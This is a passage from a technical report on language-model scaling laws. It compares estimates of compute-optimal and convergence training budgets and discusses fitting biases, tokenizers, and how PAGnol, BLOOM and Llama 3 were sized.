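|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 23 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| 10 billion | 45 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 70 billion | 66 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 18 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
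| 1 trillion | 109 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 16 | 9.7 × 10^25 |

Hoffmann and colleagues' table lists 94 tokens per parameter at 1 trillion parameters, presumably because they calculated it from slightly different constants. The refit agrees well with the training-curve estimate of 1.27 × 10^26 operations at 1 trillion parameters.

The individual constants are much less certain than the ratio they imply. The standard error of B is more than half its value. Restoring the five excluded runs raises B to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650, but moves the best ratio only to 25.6 tokens per parameter. A larger B combined with a larger β fits the measured runs almost as well, so the data only weakly constrain either constant alone.

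Many later studies used the faulty constants. The examples Besiroglu and colleagues list include an analysis of how long to train a model that will serve many users and several of Epoch AI's own studies.

### How the fitting method moves the optimum

A fitted law can be sensitive to decisions that papers often don't report. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, and 19 provided analysis code. Most of the 51 trained no model larger than 1 billion parameters.

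They then refitted laws to three sets of runs, changing one decision at a time. For budgets above 10^22 operations, the fitted optimum came out below 18 tokens per parameter when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. This is worrying because a team that believes the optimum is near 20 and tests only nearby ratios will tend to confirm its belief. Removing all models above 100 million parameters also shifted the optimum a lot.

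The starting values for the fit mattered too. On Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstructed data, a fit that started from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants barely moved from them, although a search from thousands of starting points found a better fit. Kaplan and colleagues' formula did even worse, with every fit giving an absurd optimum of a single training token. Li and colleagues thought this was partly because Kaplan and colleagues had described so little of their procedure.

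Many laboratories prefer the equal-compute method, which fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best model size, perhaps because it avoids fitting all five constants. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the method has its own biases, even on noise-free simulated data.

A parabola is symmetric, but the true curve is symmetric only if α equals β. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true optimum. For Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents the error is small, at 0.3% if the model sizes range from half to twice the optimum and about 4% if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The error is larger if a team misjudges the optimum and most of its models fall on one side of it. If the guess gets worse as budgets grow, the fitted exponent also changes, and the error increases with extrapolation.

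Czech and colleagues digitized the equal-compute data that Meta published for Llama 3. At the 3.8 × 10^25 operations of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabola method gave about 60% more training tokens than a direct fit of the five-constant formula. With compute fixed, that makes the model 1.6 times smaller and the tokens-per-parameter ratio about 2.6 times too high. They estimate that this error wastes 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Once they removed the budgets with badly centered or nearly flat curves, the two methods almost agreed.

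They recommend fitting all five constants with a method that avoids the kind of trouble Hoffmann and colleagues ran into. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares finds the best E, A and B exactly, so the program only has to search over α and β, which it can do by trying a dense grid of values.

The formula itself may be wrong, however. Since its two penalties are independent, it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on 404 published runs and found that extra data helps larger models more. They proposed the law

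L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

which is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula when k = 1 and includes an interaction otherwise. The compute-optimal ratio follows from the same algebra in both, but the fitted constants differ, and the two optimal ratios end up as much as 100-fold apart at frontier compute.

The new law was clearly better at predicting runs with unusually many or few tokens for the model's size. For runs much larger than any used in the fit, the results were mixed. The average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Videau and colleagues' own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the published runs. Their own largest runs used about 10^22 operations, so the 100-fold figure is mainly a warning about extrapolating either formula by several orders of magnitude.

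### Text and tokenizers

Several recent estimates are below 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, compared web-text filtering methods by training more than 500 models of up to 6.6 billion parameters on 11 datasets. The best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no clear trend between 10^19 and 10^22 operations.

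The ratios in the Apple study were similar for all the filtering methods, which is evidence against DeepSeek's argument that better text needs fewer tokens. DeepSeek's evidence included a higher exponent, 0.578, on a text collection called OpenWebText2. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs went through the collection's limited text more than once.

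Differences in tokenizers probably explain part of the disagreement. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models whose tokens ranged from a single character to several words. The best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, but the best amount of text stayed close to 60 bytes per parameter for English, where a byte is usually one character. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 4.57 bytes per token on English, so its optimum is about 13 tokens per parameter, compared with about 60 for a model that reads one character at a time.

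The best ratio also depends on the language. At 10^20 operations it was 58 bytes per parameter for French, 76 for Arabic and 96 for Russian, whose letters take two bytes each. When Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a meaningless byte between the bytes of English text, the best ratio rose from 62 to 91. A rule stated in tokens therefore applies to another model only if that model's tokenizer encodes a similar amount of text in each token.

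### How much uncertainty is left

The table compares the estimates as budgets for a dense model with 10 billion parameters. The last three rows extrapolate from smaller models and assume a constant ratio.

| Estimate | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal budget (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5 | 2.8 × 10^21 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted constants | 45 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
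| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 20 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Porian and colleagues | 14 to 16 | 8.4 to 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, Llama 3 tokenizer | 13 | 7.9 × 10^21 |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 10 to 12 | 6.0 to 7.2 × 10^21 |

Known errors account for the lowest and highest budgets. The others range from 6 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^22, a factor of two, and some of that spread comes from real differences in text and tokenizers.

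The range is wider for frontier models. Besiroglu and colleagues give a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for the largest runs, so the budget for a 1-trillion-parameter model could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The best size for a given budget is less uncertain because it depends on the square root of the ratio. For a 10^26-operation run, it lies between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

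Because the loss is flat near the best model size, a wrong guess doesn't waste much compute. With the refit's exponents, a team that plans for 20 tokens per parameter uses about 25% more compute than it needs if the true optimum is 4, and about 4% more if it is 40.

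## What is convergence, and how much more compute does it take?

Recent estimates of the compute-optimal budget for a 10-billion-parameter model agree to within about a factor of two. The compute needed to bring the same model close to convergence is much less certain. If "close" means a loss 2% above the lowest a model of that size can reach, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives about 12 times the compute-optimal budget, whatever the model's size. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, gives about 49 times for a model with 8 billion parameters and 7 times for one with 70 billion. With the original constants, which came from a curve fit that stopped too early, it gives about 440 and 40 times.

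### What people mean by convergence

People usually say a model has converged when its loss curve looks flat. This is weak evidence, because a learning-rate schedule can flatten the curve in a run of any length. Once the learning rate has decayed to a small fraction of its peak, the parameters hardly move, so the loss hardly changes, even if it is still far above the lowest value the model could reach. Kaplan and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate all the way to zero tends to give a fixed improvement near the end of a run, so the curve drops slightly and then flattens at a point set by the schedule.

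Noise can also hide small improvements in loss. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the final loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random seed. If an 8-billion-parameter model is within 2% of its converged loss, doubling its training would lower the loss by another 0.009 nats, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, which is too little to detect in a single run.

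Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for a plateau in the loss. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. The loss of the 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss of the larger models, trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, showed no sign of levelling off either.

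On a small corpus, convergence usually means the point where the loss on held-out text stops falling. A model trained repeatedly on the same text starts to memorize it and eventually gets worse at predicting anything else. Kaplan and colleagues used this stopping rule to measure how much more data helps, training a model of about 700 million parameters on corpora of different sizes. The stopping point depends on the corpus as much as on the model, so this definition doesn't give a single convergence budget for each model size.

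In the third sense, a model has converged when its loss is within a stated tolerance of the converged loss. Su and colleagues define the converged loss as the limit that a model of a given size approaches with unlimited fresh text, the best optimizer settings and enough training time. They found that reasonable choices of batch size, learning rate and schedule affect how fast a model approaches this limit but don't change the limit itself. The limit depends on the training text, the tokenizer and the context length. Researchers estimate it by fitting a law to finite training runs.

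Kaplan and colleagues write the tolerance as f, the percentage by which a model's loss exceeds its converged loss:

L = (1 + f) × L_∞

where L_∞ is the converged loss. They took f = 2% as an estimate of how far researchers usually train. They didn't measure common practice or derive the figure from anything, so 2% is only a convention. Still, this is the only one of the three meanings that lets a planner calculate a budget for a given model size before training starts, and all the ratios below use it.

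### A constant ratio in Kaplan and colleagues' law

In Kaplan and colleagues' law, a model is within tolerance f when the training penalty, (S_c/S)^α_S, equals f × L_∞. Solving for S, the minimum number of steps, gives

S_f = S_c / (f × L_∞)^(1/α_S)

The compute-optimal run satisfies the same equation with f_opt = α_N/α_S, or about 10%. Dividing one by the other cancels both S_c and L_∞:

S_f / S_opt = (f_opt / f)^(1/α_S)

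With α_S = 0.76, going from 10% above the converged loss to 2% above it takes about 8.5 times as many steps. For a model with 1 billion parameters, whose converged loss is 2.35 nats, this lowers the loss from 2.59 to 2.39 nats. The training penalty has to shrink fivefold, which takes more than five times as many steps because the penalty shrinks more slowly than the number of steps grows.

Compute rises by more than the number of steps, because a run that ends at a lower loss has a larger critical batch size. The correction is

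((1 + f_opt) / (1 + f))^(1/α_B)

where α_B = 0.21 is the exponent that ties the critical batch size to the loss. This comes to 1.44, and 8.5 × 1.44 is about 12. The factor of 12 applies to a team that trains at the critical batch size or well below it. A team that already uses batches far above the critical size would pay only about 8.5 times as much, since it wastes most of its tokens in both runs.

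Neither formula includes model size, so the compute ratio is 12 whether the model has 10 million parameters or 1 trillion. But both ratios depend on the fitted exponents. With the α_S of 0.67 from Su and colleagues' refit, the ratio of steps rises to 13 and the ratio of compute to 20.

The ratio is also more reliable than the budgets. For a model with 1 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues' direct comparisons give an optimum of 20 billion tokens, but their fitted equation gives about 63 billion. The two methods can differ this much and still predict almost the same loss because the loss is so flat near the best model size. The equation gives about 770 billion tokens for 2% convergence, which is 12 times its optimum but 38 times the directly measured one, so a planner should take both budgets from the same source.

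### Holding the loss fixed instead of the size

Kaplan and colleagues did not publish the factor of 12. In an appendix, they instead compared two models that finish at the same loss, a smaller one trained until it is 2% above its converged loss and a larger one stopped when it is 10% above its own.

The larger model needs a converged loss that is lower by a factor of 1.10/1.02, or 1.08. Converged loss falls only as N^−0.077, so the model has to be 2.7 times larger. Both runs end at the same loss and therefore have the same critical batch size, so the batch correction cancels. The larger model can stop training when 9.2% of its final loss still comes from the training penalty, compared with 2.0% for the smaller one. It needs 7.7 times fewer parameter updates, but each update takes 2.7 times as much compute, so the total is 0.35 times the smaller model's compute.

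Training to convergence takes about 2.8 times as much compute as reaching the same loss efficiently. This is consistent with the factor of 12, because the larger model's compute-optimal budget is about 4.3 times the smaller model's, and 12/4.3 is about 2.8.

The factor of 12 applies when the model size is fixed. The factor of 2.8 is for someone who can choose the size and wants to know how much compute training to convergence wastes. Multiplying a fixed-size model's compute-optimal budget by 2.8 rather than 12 would give far too small a budget, leaving the loss about 5.4% above its converged value instead of 2%.

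The larger, unconverged model also seems to be a fair substitute for the smaller, converged one. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text depended almost entirely on its loss on text like the training corpus, and not on how close the model was to convergence.

### How an irreducible loss changes the ratio

In Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the converged loss is E + A/N^α and the training penalty is B/D^β. A model is within tolerance f when

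B/D_f^β = f × (E + A/N^α)

At the compute-optimal point, the training penalty is α/β times the size penalty. Dividing by the converged loss gives the tolerance that a compute-optimal run reaches:

f_opt = (α/β) × (A/N^α) / (E + A/N^α)

The ratio of the budgets then has the same form as before:

D_f / D_opt = (f_opt / f)^(1/β)

With model size fixed, compute is proportional to tokens, so this is also the ratio of compute. The law doesn't include batch size and needs no batch correction. Unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' law, f_opt depends on N.

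For a model with 8 billion parameters, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a size penalty of 482.01/(8 × 10^9)^0.3478, or 0.173 nats, so the converged loss is 1.817 + 0.173 = 1.990. At the compute-optimal point the training penalty is 0.951 × 0.173, or 0.165 nats, which is 8.3% of the converged loss. Convergence to within 2% of that loss requires a training penalty of 0.040 nats, 4.1 times smaller. The exponent 1/β is 2.73, so this takes 4.1^2.73, or about 49, times as much compute.

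The next table repeats this calculation for four model sizes and both sets of constants.

| Constants | Parameters | Loss above converged at the compute-optimal point | Compute-optimal tokens | Tokens for 2% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1 billion | 16% | 23 billion | 6.3 trillion | 280 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 8 billion | 8.3% | 164 billion | 8.0 trillion | 49 |
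| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion | 4.1% | 1.3 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1 trillion | 1.7% | 16 trillion | 9.7 trillion | 0.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1 billion | 21% | 29 billion | 110 trillion | 3,800 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8 billion | 11% | 350 billion | 150 trillion | 440 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion | 5.7% | 4.6 trillion | 180 trillion | 40 |
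| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1 trillion | 2.4% | 109 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.8 |

The number of tokens needed for 2% convergence hardly changes with model size. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it is 8 to 9 trillion for models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and never exceeds about 10 trillion. Most of the converged loss is irreducible and the same for every model, so 2% of the converged loss is also nearly the same, around 0.04 nats. Reducing the training penalty to that level therefore takes nearly the same amount of text for every model.

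Compute-optimal tokens, meanwhile, grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. They grow faster than convergence tokens, so the ratio of convergence to compute-optimal tokens falls as models get larger. The two budgets are equal at about 580 billion parameters, and beyond that a compute-optimal run ends less than 2% above its converged loss. With the original constants, they are equal at about 1.7 trillion parameters.

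The advice to stop well short of convergence still holds, despite the apparent contradiction. The change is in how much training a 2% tolerance requires. For a 1-trillion-parameter model, the whole size penalty is only 0.032 nats, less than the 0.037 nats that a 2% tolerance allows. A run can therefore meet the tolerance and still have more to gain from extra training than from changing any property of the model.

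Kaplan and colleagues' law has no irreducible loss, which is why its ratio is constant. They knew the loss must have a floor, but their models showed no sign of approaching it. For a 1-trillion-parameter model, their law predicts a converged loss of about 1.4 nats, which is below the floor of around 1.7 that they guessed elsewhere in the paper might be the true one for their text. A constant ratio of 12 is therefore reasonable for the models they trained, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, but doubtful for models hundreds of times larger.

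The extra compute is again much smaller when models are compared at the same loss rather than the same size. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to 2% tolerance uses 49 times its compute-optimal budget and reaches a loss of 2.03 nats. This is 3.6 times as much compute as a compute-optimal model, which has 30 billion parameters, needs to reach the same loss. With the original constants, the compute-optimal model has 46 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model uses 9.5 times as much compute.

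The converged loss also limits how large a compute-optimal model a smaller model can match. A compute-optimal model has both a size penalty and a training penalty, while a smaller model trained on unlimited text has only a size penalty. Setting the two losses equal gives the smallest fraction of the larger model's parameters that the smaller model can have, (1 + α/β)^(−1/α). This is 15% with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, so an 8-billion-parameter model could never match a compute-optimal model with more than about 55 billion. The fraction is 10% with the original constants, and the same reasoning gives 29% under Kaplan and colleagues' law.

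Harm de Vries proposed a critical size of about 30% in 2023. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence for it in their runs, because the loss of their models never levelled off, though they left open what happens beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter. Their result doesn't rule out a limit, because in all of these laws a model approaches its limit without a visible plateau.

### What the tolerance does to the budget

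Each halving of the tolerance multiplies the budget by 2^(1/β). That is a factor of 6.7 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 11.4 with Hoffmann and colleagues'. In Kaplan and colleagues' law, where the training penalty shrinks much faster, halving the tolerance from 2% to 1% takes about 2.6 times as much compute. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratios of convergence to compute-optimal budget are:

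| Tolerance | Kaplan and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants | Hoffmann and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 18 |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 440 |
| 1% | 32 | 320 | 5,000 |

At a 10% tolerance the three laws roughly agree, because compute-optimal runs of this size end at about that point. At 1% they differ by a factor of more than 150. Without a stated tolerance, "trained to convergence" could mean anything from a run of ordinary length to one that would need more text than exists.

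A percentage of the total loss is also an odd standard, because the total includes the irreducible loss, which doesn't depend on the model. Kaplan and colleagues illustrated this with a thought experiment in which a string of random tokens is added to every piece of text. No model can predict random tokens, so every model's loss goes up by the same amount, and the distance from this noise floor becomes a more meaningful measure of performance than the loss itself. If the noise added half a nat to the loss, the 2% convergence budget for an 8-billion-parameter model would fall by almost half on Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, although the model would have learned nothing more about language.

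The alternative is to set the tolerance against the reducible loss, which is the loss minus E. A converged model still has a reducible loss, its size penalty A/N^α. If g is the fraction of that penalty that may remain as training penalty, the condition becomes B/D^β = g × A/N^α, and the ratio is

D_g / D_opt = ((α/β) / g)^(1/β)

The ratio no longer depends on model size, as in Kaplan and colleagues' law, which is the special case where E is zero. With g = 25%, the ratio is 39 using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 240 using the original ones. With g = 10%, the ratios are 470 and 6,000, respectively.

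Measured this way, a 2% tolerance on the total loss is a stricter target for a small model than for a large one. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it allows a training penalty equal to 12% of the size penalty at 1 billion parameters, 23% at 8 billion, 47% at 70 billion and 114% at 1 trillion. This loosening accounts for most of the fall in the ratio from 280 to 0.6.

A tolerance on the reducible loss also fits the way over-trained models behave. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained models of 11 to 411 million parameters at 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. For each ratio they plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes, and the points for different ratios fell on parallel straight lines. They rewrote the formula to explain this, assuming that α and β are equal:

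L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

where M is the number of tokens per parameter, η is half of α, and a and b are constants. The first term in the brackets comes from the size penalty and the second from the training penalty. Their proportion depends on M alone, so a given tolerance on the reducible loss corresponds to a fixed number of tokens per parameter. The exponents aren't exactly equal in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, but they are close. A 25% tolerance comes to about 880 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters and 710 at 70 billion.

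This would be a better convention for comparing models of different sizes, but it requires knowing E, one of the hardest constants to estimate. E is the loss of a model with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, so estimating it requires extrapolating further beyond the data than for anything else in the formula.

### Why the estimates are so fragile

The formula for the token budget shows where the trouble comes from:

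D_f = (B / (f × L_∞))^(1/β)

Because β is near 0.3, any error in the bracket is raised to a power of about three. Using the rounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, rather than the unrounded ones, raises the 2% budget for an 8-billion-parameter model from 150 trillion tokens to 270 trillion.

Small changes in the data can affect the estimate even more. When Besiroglu and colleagues restored the five runs they had excluded, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452 and E from 1.82 to 1.89. With those constants, the 8-billion-parameter model needs only 1.3 trillion tokens for 2% convergence, about 14 times its compute-optimal budget. Three fits to largely the same experiments therefore give convergence budgets of 1.3, 8 and 150 trillion tokens, a more than 100-fold range, while their compute-optimal budgets for the same model differ by less than a factor of four.

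The compute-optimal estimate is less sensitive to the fit because most experiments used token counts near the optimum, so it lies among the measured points. The converged loss lies at the end of a long, slowly falling curve, and several combinations of E, B and β can fit the beginning of that curve about equally well. A fit with a lower floor needs a smaller β to pass through the same points, so the predicted approach to the floor takes far longer.

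Sardana and colleagues showed how much the estimates can change when the fit includes longer runs. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to their own runs four times, each time allowing longer training. The converged losses and token budgets below are calculated from each fit's constants for a model with 1 billion parameters. The budgets are accurate to about an order of magnitude because the published exponents have only two decimal places.

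| Runs in the fit | β | E | Converged loss (nats) | Tokens for 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.54 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Up to 250 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.94 | 6 × 10^18 |
| Up to 500 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 2.10 | 2 × 10^18 |
| All runs, up to 10,000 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 2.26 | 3 × 10^14 |

The four fits broadly agree where there are data, predicting a loss between 2.5 and 2.7 nats for this model after 100 billion tokens. But the fit to the shorter runs predicts a converged loss 0.7 nats lower than the fit to all the runs does, and a convergence budget about 100 million times larger. Sardana and colleagues concluded that fits to runs of ordinary length overestimate how much a model gains from very long training. They also found that none of the fitted curves matched the long runs of their 150-million-parameter model well, and suspected that the formula isn't flexible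 enough to describe small and large models at once. These constants come from only 47 runs, so they are too uncertain to use for planning a run. The table mainly shows that a convergence budget calculated from short runs can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Gadre and colleagues' results look more encouraging. They fitted their law to five small runs, each with at most 411 million parameters, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. That run used 640 tokens per parameter, 32 times the compute-optimal ratio, and 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss.

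So a scaling law can predict the loss of a very long run accurately without accurately predicting how long a run must be to reach a given loss. If a law is wrong by 0.7% of the loss, a run that it places 2% above the converged loss might really be 1.3% or 2.7% above. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, reaching 1.3% takes seven times the budget of reaching 2.7%. By the same constants, the 900-billion-token run would have stopped about 4% above its converged loss, so it didn't test the last stretch of the curve, which takes most of the compute.

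Kaplan and colleagues also had to extrapolate to the 2% point for their largest models, though not nearly as far as the later studies did. Their standard run used about 131 billion tokens (250,000 steps with batches of 524,288 tokens), or roughly six passes over their corpus. By their fitted law, this leaves a model with 1 billion parameters almost 5% above its converged loss. They excluded the largest models from their fit of converged loss because those models hadn't fully converged.

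Llama 3 8B is one of the few widely used models that may have trained past the point where loss is within 2% of its converged value. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives its training run as about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which comes to 15 trillion tokens. On Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model of this size reaches 2% after 8 trillion tokens, and the run would have ended 1.6% above its converged loss. On Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, it ended 3.9% above and would have needed ten times as much text to reach 2%. Neither estimate is reliable, because neither set of constants comes from Meta's data or tokenizer. At a 2% tolerance, the claim that Llama 3 8B "trained to convergence" is true under one fit and false under the other. A different tolerance could reverse either answer, so a convergence budget, which is extrapolated from a fitted law, is meaningless without a stated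 tolerance.

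## How have the two ratios been used to plan a training run?

*PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone and colleagues, 2021) reports both budgets for four French language models, as ratios to the compute each training run used. The models, from the company LightOn and the French research institute Inria, have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each was trained on one pass over about 32 billion tokens of filtered French web text. Later teams have mostly planned around the compute-optimal budget alone.

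### PAGnol's two ratios

The first ratio, C/C_opt, is the compute a run used divided by the compute-optimal budget for the model's size. The second, C/C_conv, is the same compute divided by the convergence budget. Launay and colleagues took both budgets from Kaplan and colleagues' equations.

| Parameters | Compute used (PF-days) | C/C_opt | C/C_conv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
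| 355 million | 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 773 million | 2 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

A model is over-trained if its value in the third column is above 1 and under-trained if the value is below 1. A run reached convergence, within the tolerance used to compute C_conv, if its value in the last column is 1 or more. The 355-million-parameter model, for example, used three times its compute-optimal budget and half its convergence budget.

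Launay and colleagues considered training to convergence wasteful, so they planned around the compute-optimal point of their largest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They found that one pass over their text was enough to reach it. They trained the smaller models on the same text, which is why those models are over-trained. When every model sees the same tokens, compute grows in proportion to model size, but the compute-optimal budget grows faster, so C/C_opt falls from 9.0 to 1.3 as model size increases.

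The paper doesn't state its tolerance, but it can be estimated from the table. At every size, the convergence budget (third column) is 6 to 7 times the compute-optimal one (fourth column), and a single ratio of about 6.7 fits all four rows, allowing for rounding. Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts a constant ratio. Under that law, 6.7 corresponds to a loss about 3% above the converged loss, or about 2.4% without the batch-size correction.

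With the usual 2% tolerance, which corresponds to a ratio of 12, C/C_conv for the smallest model would be 0.75 instead of 1.3, so the model would no longer count as converged.

The 9.0 for the smallest model is also doubtful. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best model size, applied to a run at the critical batch size, gives C/C_opt values of 3.4, 2.3, 1.8 and 1.4 for the four models, from smallest to largest. The 3.4 is less than half the published 9.0, and the cause of the difference is unclear because Launay and colleagues don't show their calculation. The 1.4 is close to the published figure for the largest model, which is the one the plan depended on.

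### What the plan produced

Launay and colleagues report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 43 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 43 tokens. On French Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 43.4 for the smallest model to 37.5, 34.8 and then 28.9 for the largest, so the loss fell from 3.77 to 3.36 nats.

Training the largest PAGnol model took about 3 PF-days, as much as CamemBERT, an earlier French model that was 13 times smaller and learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. After further training on a French question-answering test, the largest PAGnol model gave exactly the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 78% for CamemBERT. It did better at summarizing news articles, where it slightly beat the previous best French model on two of three measures. A scaling law helps a team choose the size and duration of a run, but not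 the kind of model that suits its task.

The perplexities are weak evidence for the scaling law. Because of the supercomputer's job limits, Launay and colleagues trained the two largest models in several pieces, and runs sometimes restarted without the optimizer's internal state, which left artifacts in the loss curves. The largest model also used a different method of encoding word positions and a context twice as long. Going from 773 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.19 nats, more than either earlier step, although it was the smallest proportional increase in size. Some of that improvement probably came from the new position encoding and the longer context.

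For these reasons, they left both models out of the fit for their French scaling law and trained two more small models to replace them. In their fit, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.036, compared with −0.050 in Kaplan and colleagues' English law. Doubling compute therefore lowers the loss by 2.5% instead of 3.4%. They suggest that French may be harder to learn because its words take more forms, but the text, code and hardware also differed between the two studies.

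The four final runs in the table used a small part of the project's compute. Pretraining experiments took about 62,000 GPU-hours in total, while the four runs would need about 4,000 at 30% of the V100 chips' peak speed. Some of the rest went to an earlier round of models trained on OSCAR, a noisier web collection. Those models produced pornographic text even from harmless prompts, so the team switched collections and started again.

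### The same runs under later laws

PAGnol came out a year before Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, so that law's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives an independent check on PAGnol's training plan. From smallest to largest, the four models trained on about 258, 90, 41 and 21 tokens per parameter. Dividing by 20 gives C/C_opt values of 13, 4.5, 2.1 and 1.1, compared with the published 9.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.3. Both sets of values put the largest model near its optimum and the smallest far past it.

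This agreement depends on scale. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a compute-optimal run of 23 billion tokens, and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 30 billion. PAGnol's plan was sound under either law because the model was small. The same method would have failed at 100 times the size, and BLOOM was nearly an example of this.

Training at a C/C_opt of 9 or 13 wastes a moderate share of the compute. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data, a model with about 320 million parameters would need 39% less compute to reach the same loss as the 124-million-parameter model.

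The two laws give very different convergence ratios. By the same constants, the smallest PAGnol model ended about 12% above its converged loss and would need about 4 trillion tokens to come within 2%. It was trained on 32 billion, a C/C_conv of 0.008, compared with 1.3 under the other law. The constants were not fitted to French text and are unreliable when extrapolated that far, but the gap is too large for the difference in text to explain. Only the compute-optimal ratios in PAGnol's table have held up.

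### BLOOM: a size chosen from a million GPU-hours

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang et al., 2022) describes how BigScience, an open research collaboration, sized its multilingual model BLOOM. BigScience had 52 machines, each with eight A100 chips, on a French public supercomputer for 18 weeks. It set aside four machines as spares, which left 384 chips and about 1.16 million chip-hours.

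To convert chip-hours into operations, they assumed that each chip would sustain 10^14 useful operations per second. This gave 4,838 PF-days, which they rounded down to 4,500 (3.9 × 10^23 operations) to allow for downtime. The rounded budget was about 23% larger than GPT-3's.

Next they fitted a scaling law to their own English runs. It closely matched Kaplan and colleagues' law and gave an optimum of 392 billion parameters trained on 165 billion tokens, or 0.4 tokens per parameter. They treated 392 billion parameters as an upper limit. They wanted to train on 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer of BLOOM's many languages would get enough text. Dividing the compute budget by six times that many tokens gave a model of 160 to 200 billion parameters.

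Earlier work on model shape suggested 70 to 80 layers. The team timed 20 possible layouts and chose one with 176 billion parameters and 70 layers because it ran 3% faster than a close alternative with 82 layers. The full budget was enough to train a model of this size on about 370 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues published their law while BLOOM was being planned and trained. Le Scao and colleagues calculated that, under this law, the best use of their compute budget would have been a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They add that they could hardly have done this, because they didn't have enough good multilingual text. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's own paper, the team responded to the law by training the larger models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, about 7% of the planned run.

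Whether BLOOM's planned run over-trained or badly under-trained the model depends on which scaling law sets the compute-optimal budget. The run used 2.7 times the budget from Kaplan and colleagues' formula, but about a tenth of the budget from the 20-token rule.

The practical need for more text led the team to a better plan than the extrapolated optimum. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a well-sized model could match the loss of the 392-billion-parameter plan with 30% of its compute, and that of the 176-billion-parameter plan with 66%. These estimates come from a law for English web text, so they are only a rough guide to a multilingual model, but the smaller model was probably still the more efficient choice.

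### Llama 3: a compute-optimal flagship

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a plan for the opposite situation, in which text was plentiful and the developer could run its own scaling experiments first. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations, and fitted a parabola at each budget to find the best size. The best number of tokens followed a power law in compute:

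D_opt = 0.29 × C^0.537

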